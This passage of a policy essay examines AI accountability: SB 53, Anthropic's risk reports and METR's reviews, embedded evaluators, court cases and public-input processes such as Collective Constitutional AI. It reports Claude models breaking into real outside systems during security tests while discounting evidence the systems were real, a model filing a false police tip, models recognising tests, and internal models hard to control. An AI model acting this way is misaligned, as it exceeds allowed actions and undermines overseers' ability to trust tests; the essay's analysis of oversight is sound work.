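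The index has changed what companies publish. In the 2024 round, the researchers invited developers to submit reports, and each developer disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators on average. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted reports in 2025, while the researchers compiled the reports for Anthropic and five others. But the scores measure publication, so a company could score well while releasing a dangerous model. The 2025 edition also came out just before California's SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law has helped.

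### Promises and the first year of SB 53

Several developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and more joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight of those commitments, using only public evidence. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on the promise to protect model weights. Some of them may have had excellent security without disclosing it, so the study does not show how many broke that promise. But outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept it, which is enough to prevent anyone from holding the companies to it.

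SB 53 made it a legal duty for large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this duty by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. The published framework let outsiders check OpenAI's conduct against a specific text, but the Midas Project could not ask a court to settle what the text meant. Only California's attorney general can seek fines, and the office does not appear to have announced any by early December 2026. The public also cannot yet know whether developers have filed any incident reports, because the state's first summary is not due until January.

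A developer can also limit what it promises in the legally binding document. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary document that contains its safety thresholds. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin complained that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. SB 53 lets the developer decide how firmly its framework covers internal use, so the attorney general may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

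Calvin's list also included a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told Congress that the cause was best understood as a misconfigured test rather than misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back, and in its own technical assessment in September it judged that the models had behaved in a misaligned way, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. The legislators learned from the letter that the break-ins had happened, but they had no independent way to check Anthropic's reassuring interpretation.

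### A public register that leaves out the decisions

Publishing more complete information would not necessarily solve this problem. In November 2025 the Canadian government released a register of the AI systems that its departments use or are developing. Its 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies, have fields for a system's purpose, users, data sources, vendor and results. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) coded every entry for what it revealed about the algorithm, the surrounding bureaucracy and staff discretion.

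Das and colleagues found that 86% of the registered systems served internal purposes, mainly efficiency. The entries described tools and technical abilities fairly well, but gave much less detail on how staff use their judgement, what training they need or how they deal with uncertain results. Suppose a department uses such a tool to sort applications for a benefit. A rejected applicant could look up the tool's name and vendor, but might not find out whether an official can overrule it or how to challenge the result. The researchers call this "visibility without contestability", and warn that a register can reduce accountability to compliance.

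They studied only the text of the register and did not interview officials or observe the systems in use, so they cannot show that citizens are worse off than without a register. Later editions may also be less sparse than the first. Even so, the American transparency reports have a similar gap, because no state requires a developer to record who approved a release, who objected and why the objection failed. A forum questioning the decision would need that information most.

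### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk report

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, has been able to question Anthropic using information the public does not have. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and METR has reviewed sections of several with access to unpublished versions or supporting material. The August 2026 report covered, among other dangers, misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model working inside an important organisation might pursue aims nobody gave it and interfere with the organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" in February to "low", and SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to the recent break-ins.

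Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons for rating the risk "low". The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The misaligned behaviour Anthropic already knows about should cause little harm. Severe misalignment that is pervasive in a model but undetected is very unlikely. If a model does misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe.

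Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. Limited capability will offer less protection as the models improve, whereas good safeguards might have kept working.

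The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their concern came partly from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too reassured. Anthropic also acknowledges in the report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of alignment.

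The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and did not check the underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. Anthropic deserves credit for the publication of such a critical assessment, but a company with a right of veto could block the next one.

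METR had much deeper access for its second inquiry, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a model that helps build its successor could leave less time to notice and fix problems. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning threshold. In August it told the public that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

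METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they were very unsure of the figure. A combined benchmark score gave a speed-up of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions produced anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Because that range includes the threshold of two, a company could honestly report that it has not crossed the threshold while an outsider concludes that it probably has.

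METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so the public cannot settle the disagreement. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. This is a better reason than ordinary trade secrecy, since faster rivals would add to the danger METR was investigating. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and the company decided where to make them. METR could say which of its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

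Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued in September that relying on a trusted evaluator's verdict is premature. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing every invoice because accountants agree on how to check them. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, so they can learn little from another evaluator's verdict unless they can see the evidence and dispute the reasoning. Her argument allows some redaction, but it implies that each redaction does more harm than it would in a mature field.

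### Models that only the company's staff can use

Some of the most important evidence concerns models the public has never used. The August risk report revealed two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model. The more capable one, called Model 2, was already "heavily used" by staff to write software and generate training data. METR learned when such models became available to most employees, so it could place them on the same timeline as released models. It did not ask for or receive a chance to try them.

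*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If so, a disclosure system built around product launches will miss part of the most dangerous period. California's summaries of internal risk assessments are confidential and reach only a few officials.

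### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator could see such models while staff are still testing them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. This was the first step of his plan to slow the development of AI. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control.

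Anthropic announced on 15 October that the work had begun. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), but Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. This lets Anthropic control much of the evidence that readers would use to judge METR's conclusions, though METR controls the conclusions themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with others. Anthropic's rivals have made a looser promise of outside audits in the White House Accord.

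Before the pledge, preparing for outside scrutiny had already helped Anthropic find a break-in by Claude that it might otherwise have missed. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August only because they were assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

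Questions from evaluators can also improve a company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and that the survey was too small to support much of a conclusion about risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. It then issued a second version of its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make. The exchange has most of what Bovens means by debate, because an outsider questioned the account and the company prepared to revise it.

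In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that its staff have social ties to employees of AI companies and share an office building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR.

The criticism about independence is fair but incomplete. METR depends on donations and was seeking about $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026 (METR, 2025). Developers have given it access and free use of their models, so losing a developer's goodwill would damage its research even if no salary depended on it. Yet METR has repeatedly published conclusions that embarrassed Anthropic, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. The criticism that METR lacks secure authority is harder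 to answer. Anthropic chose its evaluators and writes the thresholds they help assess. It changed the threshold for automated research in the same August report that METR reviewed. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, it could tell the public but could not stop anyone from using the model.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. American agencies station examiners at the largest banks, where they read internal records and question managers throughout the year. Embedded evaluators resemble these examiners mostly in having daily access.

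| | METR at Anthropic | Auditor under Illinois law, from 2028 | Bank examiners in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | Anthropic | The developer | A public agency |
| What gives them access? | Anthropic's pledge and agreements | State law | Federal law |
| Who sets the standard? | Anthropic sets its thresholds; METR chooses its own methods | The developer writes the framework; the state sets rules for publication and reporting | Legislators and the agency |
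| Can they compel changes? | No | No | Yes, through the agency |
| What does the public see? | Conclusions, and the evidence that Anthropic does not redact | A redacted report | Formal orders, but few routine findings |

A bank cannot dismiss its examiners when they find a problem. If managers ignore a warning, the regulator can order changes, fine the bank or remove the people responsible. Banks also pay fees that fund much of this supervision. This suggests that an evaluator can take an industry's money and stay independent, as long as the company paying has no say in who does the work.

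Supervision can fail even with those powers. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Most bank supervision findings also stay confidential. People accept this secrecy partly because legislators created the supervisory agencies and can investigate them afterwards. Anthropic can give outside supervisors desks and access badges, but only a legislature can give them that public authority.

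### When an outsider finds out late

A small incident in Philadelphia shows how little an affected institution can do without such authority. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). If detectives had believed the tip, they could have spent those two months on a false lead.

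Anthropic published the case on 9 October, along with other unintended actions by its models on real websites, some run by US government agencies. It judged the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Disclosure therefore came with a substantial change in conduct. But the company investigated its own model, assessed the harm and chose the remedy. The police could complain in public but had no special power to examine the logs or decide whether the response was enough.

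None of the state disclosure laws would have helped them, because a false tip that hurt nobody is not a critical safety incident. If Anthropic had kept quiet, the police would probably never have known that a machine wrote the tip. The two-month delay also points to a weakness in reporting deadlines that start when a developer discovers an incident, since a developer that monitors its models poorly will discover problems later and can therefore report them later.

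### Warnings as evidence in court

Outsiders can also use companies' disclosures in ways the companies did not intend. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The claim relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

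The plaintiffs in the suit are seeking the judgement that the disclosure laws mostly do not provide. A court can compel documents, make witnesses answer questions and issue binding orders. Public warnings help the plaintiffs because a company can hardly argue that nobody foresaw a danger its chief executive had described. Amodei's September essay, for example, warned that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

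But a warning about the whole technology does not prove that a particular company acted unfairly. The companies could reply that they gave the warnings to prevent the harm, and that legislators should decide whether to stop an industry. California's main statute on unfair practices also lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property, which is difficult to show when the harm is a future catastrophe.

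The case could also make executives less candid. If every public warning becomes evidence for the other side, lawyers will advise them to stop issuing warnings. Legal duties to disclose reduce this problem, because a developer has to publish its risk assessments even if its lawyers object. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that replaces its warnings with false reassurances risks breaking the law.

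### What a working forum needs

Lawsuits are a slow way to judge a technology that changes every few months. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares standing institutions that might do better. Rost rates six arrangements on legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, protection from arbitrary power, the proper level of decision-making, and resilience. For accountability, Rost uses Bovens's three steps and also requires that the forum be independent and have demonstrated that it enforces its judgements.

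The US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use AI earns a "strong" rating for accountability. Manufacturers submit evidence before sale, and the agency publishes summaries of its decisions and a database of harmful events. Advisory committees and Congress ask questions. The agency can then order changes to a device's label, recall it or withdraw permission to sell it. Britain's AI Security Institute gets an "adequate" rating for accountability, helped by its published evaluations and parliamentary scrutiny. It fails on correction because it cannot demand access to a model or block a release.

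Developers' voluntary commitments fail on four of the six measures, including accountability. Rost describes self-reporting without outside verification as their only accountability mechanism, but this is no longer true of Anthropic, because METR now verifies some of its claims and questions its reasoning. The low rating still holds for the third step, judgement with consequences. Rost alone made all the ratings, using a framework Rost also developed, and acknowledges that six cases cannot separate the effect of weak institutions from that of powerful technology.

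The distinction matters because the Food and Drug Administration's powers might not be enough for frontier AI. Its reviewers can still assess most of the narrow systems they approve, and nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and test samples for traces of uranium. Evaluators of a frontier model, however, can show that it has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Rost also cites research in which models detected that they were being tested with up to 80% accuracy. A regulator that relied on test results might therefore have ample power to act but no good reason to use it until something went wrong.

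A working forum would therefore need the kind of access METR has, including training records, logs of real use and conversations with staff, and a legal right to keep that access. It would also need thresholds that the developer cannot rewrite, and the power to restrict a model's use inside the company as well as outside it. People such as the Philadelphia police would need a way to complain to the forum. The EU's AI Office comes closest, although its rules may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

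## Public input collected by AI developers

Regulators and outside evaluators mostly judge what a developer has already done. Several developers have also asked the public for views in advance, usually on how AI models should behave. These consultations could provide what Scharpf called input legitimacy by giving people a say in decisions. Whether they do depends on who chose the questions and what the company did with the answers.

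### How about 1,000 Americans wrote rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to help govern technology, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. It builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. During training, a grader model picks which of two responses to a prompt better fits a principle, and the main model learns to produce responses like the ones picked. Anthropic's staff had chosen the principles for Claude. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers drew up a second set from public votes and trained a model on it.

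A survey company recruited participants to match the American adult population in age, gender, income and geography, though it could not track race. The final sample had 1,002 people. In pilot runs, people who knew little about AI submitted confused or irrelevant statements, so the researchers admitted only those who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. Huang and colleagues did not expect this to bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of a product never discuss it. The filter probably excluded many people who don't use AI but are affected by it, such as job applicants whose letters employers screen with a model.

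Participants used Polis, an open-source website for large online discussions. Each person voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI chatbot should behave, and could add new statements after casting 30 votes. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start the discussion and took seven of them directly from ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

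The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the discussion alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. It removed statements that were hateful, duplicated or incomprehensible, as well as those that training on principles could not implement. Only 275 remained. The rejected statements included "The AI should report illegal activity" and a proposal to keep AI away from people with criminal records. Some of these ideas may be bad, but they concern what AI systems should be able to do and who should have access to them, while participants could influence only how the chatbot responded.

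Polis then grouped participants by how they voted. It placed them on a two-dimensional map, with those who voted similarly close together, and a clustering algorithm divided the map into two groups. Before the researchers removed invalid participants, the groups had 708 and 386 members.

### How Polis scores agreement

The researchers selected statements using a score that rewards support in every group, because keeping those with the most votes would have let the larger group outvote the smaller one whenever they disagreed. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, part of the documentation for Polis, explains the calculation. Each group's estimated support for a statement is its number of agree votes plus 1, divided by its total number of votes plus 2. The score is the product of these estimates across all groups. The added numbers give a statement with no votes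 a neutral estimate of one half in each group, and they stop one or two early votes from pushing the estimate to zero or one.

Suppose that 100 people vote on two statements, and that Polis has divided them into groups of 80 and 20.

| | Agree in the group of 80 | Agree in the group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 72 | 4 | 76% | 73/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.20 |
| Statement B | 52 | 13 | 65% | 53/82 × 14/22 ≈ 0.41 |

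Statement A would win a simple vote, but Statement B ranks higher because about two thirds of each group support it, while most of the smaller group reject A.

The Computational Democracy Project warns that the result depends heavily on how the algorithm draws the groups. If it had split the same 100 people into two halves with 38 supporters of statement A in each, A would have scored 0.56 and beaten B. Polis groups people by their votes, so it would rarely divide A's supporters this evenly. But if members of a religious minority vote like everyone else except on how a model should discuss their scripture, the algorithm could easily put them in a larger group, and the score would then not protect them.

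*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the experiment promising but objects that it involves "a kind of rule by the majority". That is true for minorities that Polis did not identify as groups, but a statement needed much more than majority support in each of the two groups it did find. The researchers kept statements that scored about 0.723 or more, which requires roughly 85% agreement in each group if both are equally supportive.

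Such a high threshold has a different drawback, because it excludes statements that divide people. Under one proposed statement, the AI would put the common good above individual rights, and under another it would put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the final constitution prioritized neither value. A model still has to respond when the two values conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model, so the public gave no guidance where a developer's choice matters most.

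### From votes to a trained model

The researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the threshold at 0.723. Anthropic's existing constitution, which they called the Standard constitution, contained the same number, and they feared that a very different document might disrupt training. They also merged similar statements and rewrote each one as an instruction that began "Choose the response that...".

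Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes these judgement calls with unusual candour. For example, the team was unsure whether it should have merged duplicate statements, because keeping them might have better represented majority opinion. Each decision was defensible, but the participants did not vote on the finished text.

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

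The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. Early versions of both emphasised harmlessness so heavily that one answered "hey" with an apology for its earlier harmful responses. The researchers fixed this by giving less weight to the training data on harmlessness. That choice was outside the constitution and no participant discussed it, yet it substantially changed the models' behaviour.

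The two models had almost the same abilities. The public model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and language and 85.6% on school mathematics, against 72.4% and 85.2% for the Standard model. The public model was less biased in all nine categories of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. Disability was among the categories that improved most, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. Anthropic described the overall difference in bias as clear but small.

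People who compared the two models in conversation found them equally helpful. They rated the Standard model as slightly more harmless, a difference that Huang and colleagues call only just statistically significant. Anthropic's earlier account had reported no significant difference. The models also handled some controversial questions differently. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer.

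In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Landemore cites the bias result as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. The experiment supports the claim that principles from the public can guide training without making a model less capable. It is weaker evidence that public participation caused the improvement, because Anthropic's staff might have achieved the same result by adding a principle on accessibility themselves. The researchers also had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution.

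Anthropic built the public model for research and did not offer it to customers. It later added one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) likewise counts one clause that reached a deployed model. This effect is real but small for a process that produced 95 ideas, about half of them absent from Anthropic's own document.

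### What the other consultations changed

OpenAI began with Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme launched in 2023 that funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for gathering public views. OpenAI set the general subject, and each team chose its own method and more specific questions. The grants led OpenAI to form a small team to continue the work but did not commit the company to changing any rule. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

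OpenAI then ran its own study. In February 2025, alongside a new version of its Model Spec, it announced that it had begun pilots in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI published the main results that August in *Collective alignment* (2025), which reports that just over 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. About a third were in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. OpenAI selected the prompts and four responses to each. Participants, who did not read the Model Spec itself, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking the responses and explaining their choices.

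To compare the participants' rankings with its rules, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time, and their disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preference data may have influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement might therefore reflect preferences the model had already learned rather than what the Model Spec requires.

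Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI decided which to accept through an internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reports that OpenAI adopted some of them, including one on political content. The AI news site LLMBase reported that OpenAI did not adopt others that participants had supported, such as allowing erotica for adults and political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI also said that it was less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules at the top, which users and businesses cannot override.

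OpenAI had a reasonable explanation for rejecting some popular proposals. A participant who ranks four responses to one political request can't see what happens if a campaign makes the same request a million times. But OpenAI designed the study, and it could have explained the danger of mass persuasion to participants and asked them to weigh it. It names this kind of deeper deliberation as an aim for future studies. In this study, OpenAI also did not check whether participants endorsed the amendments it had inferred from their rankings.

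Meta's Community Forums came closer to real deliberation. In 2022, Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team to bring together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss bullying and harassment in virtual reality. Forums in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 participants, discussed generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. Meta chose the subjects and decided what to do with the conclusions. Ovadya and colleagues say the AI forums only informed Meta's policies and product decisions, so outsiders would struggle to trace a particular rule to the forums.

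Anthropic ran the largest exercise. Over seven days in December 2025, an AI interviewer held open-ended conversations with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. Anthropic asked what they wanted from AI, whether they had got it and what they feared. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* quotes one respondent who credited Claude with helping to reach a correct diagnosis after nine years of wrong ones. Anecdotes like this can alert a company to benefits and dangers its staff had not imagined.

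However, the interviews did not ask users to choose between possible rules. Anthropic says that the findings "help shape how we build Claude", which is too general to link them to any particular decision. The participants were also existing users who chose to take part, so they do not represent the public, even though there were 80,000 of them. In a separate Anthropic survey, Americans across party lines said they wanted accountability from AI companies. A company cannot provide accountability by interviewing people and then deciding alone how to act on their answers.

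Landemore wants the companies to use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people about what AI should do and what it should never do. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so a company could ask in a week questions that would take a government years to ask. Landemore accepts that the result would have limited legitimacy, partly because the models that summarise the responses might distort them. She cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 frontier models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models tended to show a narrower range of moral views than people around the world hold. Anthropic's interviews carry the same risk on a smaller scale, because Claude sorted the respondents' hopes into categories.

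### Who wrote Claude's constitution in 2026

Anthropic replaced its list of principles in January 2026 with a long constitution that explains the reasons behind them. By then it had known for more than two years how to gather principles from the public and train a model on them, but it drafted the new constitution in a more traditional way. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of it, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts.

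In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith thank dozens of colleagues and 17 outside commenters, among them a Catholic bishop, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain and several AI safety researchers. They also credit several Claude models with comments and some first-draft text. Claude therefore had a more direct part in the drafting than its users did. Landemore criticises Anthropic for leaving out the tens of millions of people who talk to the model.

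Anthropic had practical reasons to proceed this way. Writing a coherent argument of many pages by majority vote is harder than voting on 275 separate sentences. A few well-chosen experts may also improve passages on technical problems, such as when a model should accept correction from its developers, more than a thousand non-specialists would. But these reasons don't explain why there was no public stage at all. Anthropic could have asked a representative group to set priorities before the drafting, or published a draft and answered the main criticisms before it trained models on the final text.

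Since then Anthropic has consulted more widely, though still by invitation. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes dialogues with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and plans for others with lawyers, psychologists and civic institutions. The company says only that these conversations "might inform" the constitution. In one of them, scholars of character suggested that people behave better when they can turn to a mentor, so researchers experimented with giving Claude a tool that returned a reminder of its ethical commitments. With the tool, Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests.

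This is a good example of what outsiders can contribute, but Anthropic was free to test or ignore the scholars' idea, and nobody had chosen the scholars to speak for the public. OpenAI has kept collective alignment as one way it gathers feedback on the Model Spec, which it says evolves partly in response to such feedback. At both companies, staff still decide how to interpret the feedback.

### How much power did participants have?

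People who study public participation have long distinguished being heard from having power. The best-known account is *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, published in 1969 by Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American government on citizen participation in urban renewal. The ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials use meetings to win people over or to treat their objections as a problem to cure. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because people may speak but have no assurance that anyone will act. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give people a real share in the decision.

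Collective Constitutional AI belongs on the consultation rung with respect to Claude's behavior, because Anthropic asked the public for principles and then chose which to use. Participants had more power over the research model, which the researchers trained on every principle that passed the threshold, but no customer ever relied on that model. Meta's Community Forums are also on the consultation rung. Unlike the Polis voters, forum members heard one another's reasons, which may have led to better-considered opinions but did not make Meta any more obliged to follow them.

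Arnstein wrote about city residents and officials, and her ladder does not show what a company would have to promise to move up it. The Democracy Levels framework, which Ovadya and colleagues modelled partly on the levels of automation in self-driving cars, is more precise. Its six levels are based on how much of a decision the company hands over.

| Level | What the public process does | What this could mean for Claude's constitution |
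|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Anthropic writes the text alone |
| 1 | Informs the decision | Anthropic considers the public's principles and uses those it likes |
| 2 | Produces a decision ready to apply | Anthropic adopts the public's text unless it amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | Anthropic must adopt the text if it is feasible |
| 4 | Starts automatically in set circumstances | A binding process takes place before every major new model |
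| 5 | Governs itself | Public bodies also decide when and how such processes take place |

Ovadya and colleagues place both Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's AI forums at level 1. They say Anthropic could have reached level 2 by announcing beforehand how it would merge, accept or reject the public's statements, and level 3 by promising to adopt the result. Neither step would have required new technology.

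A process at a higher level isn't always better. Meta's Oversight Board is at level 4 when it makes binding decisions about individual posts, although it wasn't designed to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also judge a process by its quality, including whether its members are representative and well informed. If a company bound itself to the results of a badly run survey, the survey's participants would have power, but there would be no good reason to expect a good decision. Citizens' assemblies, which governments have often convened, try to achieve this quality by giving a representative group time and evidence.

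The companies' consultations have also been limited in subject, mostly concerning how chatbots should respond. None asked the public to decide how much risk of catastrophe a release may carry. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for handing over a decision is strongest when it imposes substantial burdens on other people who can't reasonably avoid them. Their example is the safety thresholds that a developer must meet before it releases a more capable model. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not cover a company's governance decisions, and warned that it might distract people from them.

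### Participation-washing and the companies' defence

A company that consults people about minor matters may look democratic while it keeps control of the important ones. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), by Mona Sloane and colleagues, calls this participation-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. It points out that many people already contribute to AI without having any say in it, for example by labelling data or producing the text and images used to train models. Inviting a few of them to a workshop does not change who owns the system or profits from it.

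The 2025 OpenAI study partly supports this charge. OpenAI introduced it by rejecting the idea that one institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, but then settled the disputed points through its own internal review. Someone who read only the introduction might think participants had decided more than they did.

The best defence is that the companies have been open about these limits. Anthropic published its data and examples of the statements it left out, and Huang and colleagues did not claim that their participants expressed the will of the American public. OpenAI also released its data and admitted that a process with many automated parts might not confer enough legitimacy. A firm that wanted only good publicity would have little reason to give its critics this material. Small experiments also let staff learn how to run a consultation before anything important depends on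 it.

This defence works better against the accusation of deceit than against the complaint about power, and it weakens with time. In 2023 Anthropic could fairly call its work a first attempt, but repeating first attempts does not give participants more influence. The drafting of the 2026 constitution was an obvious opportunity to give them more.

*Going Public* (2023), a study by Lara Groves and colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and society, drew on interviews with 12 industry practitioners and experts in participation. Interviewees generally believed that public involvement could make AI more beneficial, but they described it as expensive, scattered between teams and hard to apply to general-purpose systems with no clear set of users. Some worried about exploiting participants, and companies had little incentive to publish what they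 did. As a result, the companies' work with the public was piecemeal, gave participants no power to decide and had little lasting effect.

Twelve interviews can't show how common these obstacles were, and the study came out before most of the consultations described here. Cost has also become less of an obstacle, since Anthropic could interview some 80,000 people in a week. A company could still argue that it has good reason to keep the final decision, because it, not the participants, will have to answer in court for a dangerous model, and it may hold security information that it cannot safely share with them. This is a fair argument for a veto in exceptional cases but not for unlimited discretion, since a company at level 2 could keep a veto and still have to explain each use of it under rules it had published in advance.

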